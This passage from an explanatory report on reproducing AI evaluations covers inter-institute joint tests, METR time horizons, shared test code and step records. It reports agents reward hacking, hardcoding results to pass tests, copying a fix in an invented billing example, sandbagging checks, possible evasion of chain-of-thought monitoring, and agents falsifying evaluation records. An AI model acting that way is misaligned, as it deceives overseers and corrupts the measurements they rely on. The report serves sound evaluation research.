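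The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gaps to the code that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

If Singapore had worked alone, it could have repeated the test many times and got close to 89.9% each time. The usual error margins wouldn't have revealed a fault in the code that reads the answers either, because they only account for chance in the choice of questions. The UK and US reported margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5 points, which match the standard error for a random sample of 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test.

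On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The UK obtained a score of 73.3 and Singapore 77.5, both with basic instructions. The US, which spent longer refining its prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, obtained 82.7.

The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.7 points, so a σ_L of 5 is at least plausible when evaluators choose their own prompts. Three sites give only a rough estimate, though, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 30 points.

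For GSM8K, the standard deviation between sites was 3.4 points before the debugging and 0.9 after. The larger figure is the better guide to how much an ordinary published score would vary between sites, because other institutes have rarely helped debug the test behind it.

#### February 2025

The second exercise examined whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones, with the same settings but a slightly different computing environment. These repeat runs were close to a reproduction, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) doesn't compare the sites' scores.

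Human scoring also added variation. Each institute judged the answers in its own languages, so an apparent difference between two languages could also be a difference between two groups of annotators. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the exercise, attributes more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. It also reports that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The verdicts of a language model used as a judge differed from the human verdicts on 18.9% of the Japanese answers.

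#### July 2025

The cybersecurity part of the third exercise came closest to the design in the second part of ISO's standard (2025), in which each laboratory measures the same sample several times. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first agreed on a baseline for two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each site then varied different settings.

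Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed the combined results in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Their best-fitting statistical model had terms for task, AI model, temperature, tokens, tools and prompt, but none for the institute that ran the test, so it gives no estimate of σ_L. If all three institutes ran the full baseline, publishing those scores by institute would be enough for a first estimate.

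The exercise showed the limits of repetition. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. On one task, both AI models failed all ten times. At least one agent had been unable to download a file from inside the test environment, although the researchers could open it in an ordinary browser. The instructions for another task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable agent might have found ways around these faults.

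The report also contradicts itself. The detailed results show that raising the temperature lowered Model E's scores and hardly affected Model F's, but the key findings swap the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the swapped version. The detailed results are probably right, because they include a chart of each model's scores and a separate analysis in which Model E's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Readers can catch this mistake only because the report includes the detailed results. An institute that simply reran the tests couldn't have caught it.

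### Measuring change with the same instrument

Using the same evaluator each time makes it easier to measure how much AI has changed. If an evaluator always scores models five points too high, the error cancels out when it subtracts last year's score from this year's. With the figures used above, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.8 points if one evaluator did both, and √(29 + 29) ≈ 7.6 points if two evaluators did one each. A ten-point improvement would be convincing if it came from one evaluator, but with two it could easily be due to the change of evaluator.

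METR's time-horizon series is a good example. METR hires experienced professionals to do its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's results. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. For a model with h = 2 hours and b = 1, the chance is 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. METR plots h against the models' release dates to estimate how quickly time horizons double.

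#### The move to version 1.1

In January 2026 METR changed both the tasks and the software. It added 73 tasks and removed or revised others, which increased the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also replaced Vivaria, a platform it had built itself, with UK AISI's open-source Inspect. The estimates changed even though the models hadn't:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
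|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Only one of these new estimates, for GPT-4 1106, fell outside METR's old 95% confidence interval. But estimates for the oldest models fell and those for newer models rose, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means growth of about 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6.

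METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. To isolate the effect of the software, it ran five models on the old tasks using both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. The other three showed no significant difference, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. On the new tasks, the estimates for three models were almost the same on both platforms.

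An outside evaluator would have struggled to run this comparison without the old tasks, both platforms and the earlier results, all of which METR had. But the change of platform affected some models more than others, so an evaluator's error may not cancel out completely when the evaluator compares two models.

#### Limits of a steady instrument

A consistent series can still give the wrong trend. METR says it had no rigid criteria for adding tasks, and that the new ones probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In a separate note on limitations, METR (2026) says the set of possible tasks behind its suite isn't very well defined, so different reasonable extrapolations could produce quite different trends. Another evaluator that wrote its own software tasks might find a doubling time much longer or shorter than 131 days. METR's confidence intervals don't account for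 this, because METR calculates them by resampling its own tasks and runs.

An evaluator also can't keep using the same test indefinitely. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As models solve nearly all of those tasks, the estimates also depend more on how METR analyzes the results. METR therefore has to replace its tasks just when the newest models are hardest to measure, and it can't run the new tasks on old models that developers have withdrawn.

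### One auditor for every benchmark

Some critics of developers' self-reported scores want an outside auditor to run all the benchmarks that appear in model announcements. In one version of the proposal, a developer would submit each model at least a week before release, and the auditor would commit to publishing the results. The auditor would use the same standard procedure for every company. If a developer preferred its own harness, the auditor could run that too and publish both scores side by side.

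This would greatly improve comparisons between models. Developers could no longer choose which scores to report after seeing them, or compare ten attempts by their own model with one attempt by a rival's. The auditor's error would also largely cancel out in the rankings, as it does in METR's trend. Mixed funding from companies, governments and donors could make the auditor less dependent on any one developer.

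But many important decisions depend on whether a model passes a fixed threshold, and the auditor's error still affects those decisions. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 80 or more on a hacking test, and a certain model would average 85 across all evaluators. With σ_L = 5 and σ_r = 2, a single auditor that averaged ten runs would have a 16% chance of putting the model below 80. If four independent evaluators did one run each, their average would have about a 3% chance of falling below 80.

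A single auditor's mistakes would also affect the whole industry. If its harness were too weak, it would underestimate every company's models, and nobody would have other scores to compare against. Separate auditors for coding, biology and cybersecurity would bring more expertise, but each test would still have only one evaluator.

A small change to the proposal would address much of this. The main auditor could run every benchmark, while a second evaluator with its own harness and staff retested a random sample of the models. Most scores would remain comparable, and the auditor could use the retested models to estimate how far the two evaluators' results differ and include that difference in its error margins.

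## Openly available test automation

Hiring a second evaluator would cost much less if the first one published its test as code that anyone could run. The second evaluator wouldn't have to guess the prompts, retry rules or scoring method, and if the two scores still differed, there would be fewer possible reasons.

### What a runnable package contains

A complete package has five parts:

- the task definitions, which include each problem, its files, and the answer or tests used to mark it
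- a pinned software environment, which specifies the exact version of each program
- the harness
- the scorer
- a configuration file with the settings for a particular run, such as the model's name, the token limit and the number of attempts.

Many evaluators build such packages with Inspect, open-source software that UK AISI released in May 2024 and develops with Meridian Labs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the software divides a test into a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answers, and a scorer. The solver can range from a single model request to a complete agent. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator could publish its harness and scorer but keep its questions private. Outsiders could then study the procedure on their own questions, although they couldn't reproduce the score.

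Epoch AI runs its own evaluations in Inspect, and METR moved to it in January 2026. Apollo Research also switched, partly because converting its tests to its partners' software had been painful. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the company says it hopes Inspect will become the standard way to share tests.

### Rerunning the 83-of-100 test

Suppose the first evaluator built its software-repair test in Inspect and published the whole package, including the 100 tasks and the log of its run. A second evaluator could rerun the test as follows:

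1. Find the versions of Inspect and of the test in the log, and install those instead of the latest ones.
2. Build the sandbox, an isolated environment such as a Docker container, in which the model can run commands safely. The build instructions need to specify exact software versions, or they may produce a different environment a year later.
3. Extract the original settings from the log with the command `inspect log export-config`, which writes them to a file. The command `inspect eval --run-config` then starts a new run from that file, as UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* explains.
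4. Get access to the same version of the model.
5. Run a few tasks and read the results to make sure that nothing is broken, then run all 100.
6. Compare the two sets of results task by task.

The second step can be difficult even for a large company. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

The second evaluator also has to be careful with someone else's code. Inspect can resume an interrupted run from its log, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* warns that this executes code named in the log, and advises resuming only from trusted logs. An evaluator who doubts the original result should therefore read the code first and run it on an isolated machine.

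The package settles many of the choices that could explain why one evaluator gets 83 and another 71, but not all of them:

| Choice | Does the package settle it? |
|---|---|
| Tasks, prompts and tools | Yes |
| Limits on messages, tokens, time and cost | Yes, if the first evaluator set them |
| Resubmission after a wrong answer | Yes. In Inspect's standard agent, `attempts=3` allows up to three submissions |
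| Scoring by a program | Yes |
| Scoring by a language model | Only if the first evaluator specified the model. By default, the tested model grades itself |
| Treatment of cheating | Only if the scorer includes rules for it |
| Version of the tested model | Only if the provider keeps that version available and unchanged |
| Hardware and software that run a hosted model | No, because the provider chooses them |

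The default grader can make comparisons between models misleading, because if two evaluators run identical code on different models and neither specifies a grader, each model grades its own answers.

#### Version numbers

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 tests, each with a version such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the maintainers increase the number when a change could affect scores, such as a new prompt or a corrected scorer. They advance the letter when only the commands for running the test change.

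Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* compares GPT-4o's results on two versions of MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions. The model won medals in 18.2% of the competitions under version 3-A and 31.8% under version 4-B, which has a longer time limit. The guide attributes the improvement to the extra time, but the standard errors are 8.2 and 9.9 percentage points, so chance could explain the whole difference.

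If an evaluator has tested an old model on version 3 of a test and a new model on version 4, it can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests either rerunning the old model on the new version or running the new model on the old version. Both options cost money, and the first is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model.

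### When separate implementations disagree

In 2023 Hugging Face found that three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, could give the same model very different scores. Newer software has the same problem. *SafetyRepro* (2026) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three widely used packages, including Inspect, with nominally the same settings and 300 questions per test. The model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because the standard error of a score on 300 questions is at most 2.9 points.

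The packages measured different things. One compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the full text of each answer, Inspect compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, and the third used another method. *SafetyRepro* therefore doesn't attribute the gap purely to the software. A reader who saw only "TruthfulQA" and a score wouldn't know which of these tests the evaluator had run.

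Separate implementations of a test can also produce similar scores. Epoch AI found that four libraries that run GPQA-Diamond use different prompts and temperatures, but that most developers' own scores on the test were close to Epoch AI's. That comparison used each developer's best model, so it provides little evidence about weaker ones. The prompt may matter less when a capable model reasons in writing and then picks an answer than when the score depends on the probabilities of particular words.

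#### Does sharing code help?

The strongest evidence that openly available test automation helps comes from the 2024 joint test of Llama, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes' mathematics scores moved much closer together after debugging. But the institutes also read transcripts together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shared code alone.

*CARE-MH* (2026) reran two mental-health benchmarks in a common framework and closely reproduced the original results for one of them, CounselBench. Neither rerun compared teams that had the code with teams that had only a written description. That comparison would be a better test of how much sharing the code helps.

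Shared code also doesn't guarantee that two evaluators will run the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes the repository of the same name, reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation package, and compared the results with the official records question by question. On one benchmark, the same HELM recipe had selected different examples, so the scores weren't comparable. On another, the official records contained empty answers from the model Pythia, which had therefore scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced text and scored slightly above zero.

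Differences can also come from the software that runs the model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) points out that these programs can differ in how they format prompts, split text into tokens and choose words. It also says that major papers either don't name the program or describe it vaguely.

Epoch AI ran open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, or had lower token limits than they advertised. Others rejected requests when they received too many. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it normally avoids when it publishes scores, so a careful evaluator would probably see smaller differences between providers. Providers had more trouble with the new GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, and new models are usually the ones evaluators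 most urgently want to test.

### What NIST and the international network recommend

NIST published a draft of its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST doesn't appear to have finalised the guidance; the international network's July 2026 guidance still links to the draft.

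Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that NIST's draft recommends documenting what a test measures, giving confidence intervals or standard errors, and limiting claims to what the test supports, and warns that giving models internet access is a particularly consequential choice. According to researchers at Princeton University, NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for safety evaluations of agents.

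The network includes government bodies from nine countries and the EU. It first published a list of points on which its members agreed, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced in February. The July document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is more detailed and addresses third-party evaluators directly. It recommends that they:

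- label each version of the test code
- use established software, such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, to query models, handle errors and save logs
- keep full logs of the tested model and of any language model that grades it
- record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code
- record which settings they tried and rejected
- check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

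The six recommendations are good habits, but most are about keeping records, and an evaluator could follow them all and still publish only a total score. The guidance also excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards) and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. Much of the work of METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI therefore falls partly or wholly outside its scope.

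To prevent evaluators from tuning their harness to the questions used for the final score, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and scoring only the other 20–30%. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. This split makes the results of small tests less precise. With 25 of the 100 repair tasks, a score near 83% would have a standard error of 7.5 points, compared with 3.8 for all 100.

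The network also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and to investigate any large discrepancy. This can catch a badly configured model, but it could also make evaluators less independent. If they look for faults only when they disagree with the developer, they will correct more of the errors that move their score away from the developer's than of those that move it closer. They could reduce this bias by doing the same checks when the scores agree.

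### Limits of shared code

#### Randomness and changing judges

Two runs of identical code can give very different scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same configuration of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools, 23 times on 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, chance alone could make two runs differ by about 15 points (1.96 × √2 × 5.4).

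Some of the variation came from the grading. In each run, language models wrote new marking criteria for each task and then applied them, so the same answer could meet the criteria in one run but not in another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* recommends using fixed rules wherever a program can check the outcome, and a language model only for qualitative judgements.

Even with fixed criteria, a different judge can change the results. *CARE-MH* found that newer judge models produced substantially different results with the same questions, prompts and tested models. The original paper on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate AI research, used a January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench* tells users to keep the same judge when they compare models, but they can keep an OpenAI judge only while OpenAI offers it. An evaluator that expects others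 to check its work years later would do better to use an open-weight judge and keep a copy.

#### Expert skill and cost

Sharing code lets others repeat a known attack on a model's safeguards, but not the search that found it. UK AISI could have given OpenAI a script that reproduced its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so that OpenAI could confirm the attack worked. If a second team of experts started from scratch and found no jailbreak, that could mean the model was safer than UK AISI thought, or that the team had less skill or time.

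Even free code can be expensive to run. A good desktop computer is usually enough hardware. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 GB of free disk space and says that some tests need up to 32 GB of memory. Using the model can cost much more than the hardware. With a limit of 10 million tokens per task, one rerun of the 100 repair tasks could use up to a billion tokens.

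#### Faults that every user shares

A fault in shared evaluation code can affect everyone who uses the relevant feature, and Inspect now has many users. A recent list of fixes from the UK AI Security Institute includes one that stops an agent's commands from bypassing Inspect's transcript recording and output checks. Another corrects a function that could leave out some tasks when it read a log.

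Having many users also makes faults easier to find, while an evaluator working alone with private code would have to find its own mistakes. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of work on Inspect Evals, which then had just over 70 tests, and the quality checks introduced to make results reproducible. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the project and asks users who find a problem to upload logs that demonstrate it.

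Users of shared code are most likely to notice faults that cause crashes or strange scores. If a scorer passes faulty repairs but the scores look normal, the fault could go unnoticed for a long time, so rerunning shared code doesn't remove the need for replication.

### Models that change or disappear

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models threaten reproducibility however good the test code is. A provider can change a model without changing its name. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. Anyone who reran the March test in June would have failed to reproduce the result, though the models had not necessarily become better or worse at arithmetic. Both tested versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available.

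Michaelov and colleagues also point out that a closed "model" may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components. If the score changes, an outsider can't tell whether the provider changed the language model or one of these other components. They conclude that closed models are suitable for evaluation "only in principle". To make them suitable in practice, providers would have to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period, and give credible assurances that it hadn't changed. They knew of no provider that did all this.

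The main reply is that dated versions and good records reduce the problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, shows how to do this. For open-weight models, it fixed the weights and the software that ran them. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which their developers host, it recorded each model's identifier and the time of each run. It also saved the answers so that others could rescore them under different rules, and the same rules would always give the same result.

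This reply is convincing for some claims but not others. If an evaluator claims that a model wrote a working exploit, anyone who has the exploit can test it, even if the model is no longer available. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this kind of proof. Hidden components also matter less when the claim is about a commercial product, because customers use those components too.

But saved answers aren't enough to check a claim that a model solves 83% of repair tasks or can't do something dangerous, because someone may need to run the model again with another harness or more tokens. A second evaluator could tell from a date and version name that the model might have changed, but would still need access to the old model to rerun it.

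The developer could solve this problem by keeping each tested checkpoint and giving evaluators access to it on request, even after withdrawing it from sale. Michaelov and colleagues note that open weights make this much easier, because anyone can store and share a copy if the licence permits it. Evaluators should still record the hardware and software they used, since the same weights can behave differently on another system.

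## Detailed step records

When a developer has withdrawn a model, the best remaining evidence is often the record of what it did. A complete step record of one run contains:

- the model's name and version, the harness and its settings
- the instructions, including the harness's own prompt and its list of tools
- everything the model wrote, including its reasoning if the developer supplies it
- each tool call and its result, including errors
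- the time and tokens used, any retries, and the points at which the harness shortened the history
- the scorer's verdict, and any later change by a human reviewer.

### Six steps of a software repair

Suppose one of the 100 tasks in the invented case concerns a billing program that gives the wrong total when an order includes a refund. The instructions tell the model to repair the program without searching the internet for the published fix. The main part of the record might look like this:

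| Step | Action | Result | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report and lists the project's files | 212 files | "One function probably handles all refunds." |
| 2 | Runs the program on a $100 order with a $20 refund | A total of $120 | "It adds the refund instead of subtracting it." |
| 3 | Searches the whole machine for files that mention refunds | A newer copy of the program in a backup folder | "This copy may already have the repair." |
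| 4 | Opens the newer copy | The corrected function | "I can make the same change." |
| 5 | Copies three lines into the project and runs it again | A total of $80 | "The total is right now." |
| 6 | Submits the repair | All 14 hidden tests pass, so the scorer records a success | None |

A second reader could dispute that success because the model copied the answer. The evaluator could reply that the model had already found the cause in step 2 and that a human programmer would also look at a newer copy.

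A definition of cheating may not settle whether a particular run counts as cheating. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. The evaluator left the newer copy on the machine by mistake, so opening it arguably exploited a bug, but the instructions ruled out only an internet search. If the second reader's view prevails, the score falls from 83 to 82. Someone who saw only the total wouldn't know that the run was disputed.

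### Checks that need no new runs

With all 100 records, a reader can replace the scoring method as well as apply a stricter or more lenient rule to the same verdicts. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every test case but very rarely passed manual review. If the records include the finished repairs, an experienced programmer could review and score them. That second score might be more relevant than the first to a claim about unsupervised maintenance.

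The records also separate refusals from wrong answers. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' knowledge of biology, corrects its scores for refusals. On two of its tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, yet they outscored an unreleased model on the questions they answered. A model that refused 40 of 100 questions and got 45 of the other 60 right would score 45% on the whole test but 75% on the questions it attempted. The second figure is a better measure of the model's knowledge, unless it refused mainly the hardest questions.

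A reader can look for broken tasks in the same way. A run that fails because a file was missing or a website was down is poor evidence about the model's skill. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

Finally, readers can use the records to check that the evaluator used the harness it described. If the report specifies one submission per task and the record contains three, the difference might explain a gap between two evaluators' scores. The model is harder to confirm. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing the address that evaluators use to reach it. The record would then show the same model name even though the weights had changed.

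### GPT-5.4: from 13 hours to 6

METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes on METR's tasks came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations. METR estimated that the time horizon of recent models doubles every 131 days, so the difference is equivalent to about five months of progress.

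A relatively small number of verdicts can move the estimate that far, because a time horizon of this length depends heavily on runs of the longest tasks. Six runs of each of METR's 31 longest tasks make only 186 runs. When METR tried discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

OpenAI argues that readers should be able to see which successes an evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. Both estimates for GPT-5.4 are public, which answers the last question. To contest the decisions themselves, an outsider would need:

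1. the step records of the disqualified runs, including any reasoning that the reviewers relied on
2. the exact task instructions, to see what they prohibited
3. the rule for identifying cheating, and each reviewer's verdict before they discussed the case
4. a random sample of the runs that nobody flagged
5. the data and code for recalculating the time horizon.

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so a critic who disagreed about a run's outcome could change it in the data and see how much the estimate moved. But some of METR's tasks are private, and publishing their step records would reveal the tasks.

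The unflagged runs matter because the critic might think METR was too lenient. Someone who sees only the disqualified runs can argue that one of them should have counted as a success, which would raise the estimate towards 13 hours. Evidence for an estimate below 6 hours could come only from runs that METR accepted.

METR believes that the exact wording of the task instructions, and of the prompts in the harness, can influence how often a model cheats. An instruction such as "get all the tests to pass" might lead a model to take shortcuts that a clearer one would have prevented. In that case, the critic might accept that the model cheated but blame the test for some of the cheating.

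### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most evaluators have released far fewer records than the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University. For the leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The team released the logs of every run, which together contain 2.5 billion tokens of requests and responses.

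The researchers searched the logs with Docent, a tool in which language models look for behaviour that the user describes. Their main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts, less than 8% of the total, from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (research on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers).

Some successes were undeserved. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Because there were so few cases, looking up answers probably changed few of the leaderboard's rankings. On the other two benchmarks, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

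Faults that lowered scores seem to have been more common. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. The agent would have failed some of those tasks anyway, so the obstacles probably caused a smaller share of the failures.

Other failures came from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and record the failure separately. Agents therefore sometimes explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark counted the explanation as an answer. Because the benchmark also instructed agents not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the correct information.

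The scores also did not show how harmful a failure would have been. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. Kapoor and colleagues found agents taking actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong card. A company choosing a booking agent would care more about this than a few points of accuracy.

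The most serious discovery was that the official code for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, included an agent whose prompt had questions from the test itself among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak in the logs after paying for the runs, and they dropped that agent's results. Reading the logs of a small trial first might have saved the money.

When the team released its logs, the benchmarks were already public and the models already available. An evaluator with private tasks and an unreleased model would have much more to protect.

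### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. To look for it, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove the tested abilities or block its release. A model that acts to keep its abilities would then have an incentive to answer badly.

GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third, where it had an incentive to stay below 50%. Those scores alone suggest that the model doesn't sandbag.

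Apollo also had access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, and in 0% of the comparison samples, where it had no such reason. The model may therefore have answered honestly because it had no inclination to sandbag, or because it realised the testers were looking for sandbagging.

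The high score limits how much the second explanation can account for. If the model got 0.4% of the answers wrong, and all of those errors were in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, it still answered 99.2% of that group correctly (1 − 0.4/48). So the good result doesn't come only from samples in which the model visibly recognised the test. But it may have recognised the test in the others without writing so, which is hard to rule out with any record of its text.

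Apollo's finding is a good argument for giving evaluators access to a model's reasoning. The finding also depends on a judgement about what counts as a "moderate" sign, and a second reader would need to see the same reasoning to check that judgement.

### Limits of the records

#### Too much to read

A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 60 working years to read the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs, assuming a token is about three-quarters of a word. Much of the text probably repeats, because agents usually resend their history with each request, but nobody will read it all. METR likewise relied on what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" for the Hugging Face transcripts.

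Evaluators therefore need to test their AI readers. Kapoor and colleagues examined a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged, which is a sensible way to find false alarms but doesn't show how many cases the tool missed. Suppose a tool flags 50 runs and 45 of them involve cheating. 90% of its flags are correct, but if it missed another 45 cheating runs, it found only half of them.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged runs would help to close this gap. If a person reads 100 of them carefully and finds no cheating, the rate of cheating among the unflagged runs is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). A set of 1,000 unflagged runs could still include up to about 30 missed cases, so a larger sample is worthwhile when a few verdicts could change the conclusion.

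#### Missing reasoning

Developers often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, and evaluators don't all get the same access. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in their evaluations of its models since GPT-5. But Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's for *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. In such a study, an evaluator can check one company's model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but must infer this from behaviour for another company's model, which makes the comparison less even.

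The missing reasoning matters more for some behaviours than for others. In the billing example, a reader could see that the model opened the newer copy even without the last column of the table. Sandbagging may leave no such trace, because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake.

#### Material that evaluators can't publish

A step record contains the task, so publishing the records for all 100 repairs would also publish the tasks and 83 accepted solutions. The evaluator could delay the release or publish only some of the records, as it could with the questions.

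Records can also include names, email addresses and passwords that an agent came across while browsing. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the model's successful answers may themselves be dangerous. The evaluator can remove such passages, but readers may then be unable to check the verdict. For example, if a report claims that a model gave a working recipe for a toxin, readers need the recipe to check that claim. Giving qualified reviewers controlled access to such records makes more sense than publishing them.

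#### Reasoning and computation

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, just as it writes its answer, and the reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The model in the billing example might have recognised the bug from its training data and still written out a step-by-step diagnosis. Written reasoning is useful evidence when it reveals a plan to cheat, particularly if the model then carries it out, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of good conduct.

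If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR was reassured that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought and that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

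*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The improvement may well be real, but to confirm it, reviewers would have to examine what the models did, including in runs that no detector flagged, rather than rely on what the models wrote about their intentions. METR thinks a normal pre-release evaluation can't rule out learned evasion, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

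#### Protecting the record

The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated, so software that the agent can't access should write the record during the run. The evaluator can then immediately give a hash of the file to another organisation, so that later changes can be detected. A hash can't correct a record that was already false when the evaluator saved it, and anyone who rescored that record would be scoring events that never happened.

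## Published item-level results

An evaluator that can't publish its step records may still be able to publish a table of outcomes, with one row per run. For the software-repair test, each row would give a task code, the model, the run number and whether the repair passed. The table wouldn't contain the tasks or the model's answers.

An outsider who has the table of item-level results can recalculate the error margins, compare models on the same tasks, look for tasks with odd results, and test whether a conclusion holds under another statistical method. An outsider who has only a total score can do none of this.

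### Comparing 83 with 87

Suppose a second model solves 87 of the 100 repair tasks. How much the four-point lead means depends on how often the two models succeed on different tasks:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 81 | 70 |
| Only the first model solves | 2 | 13 |
| Only the second model solves | 6 | 17 |
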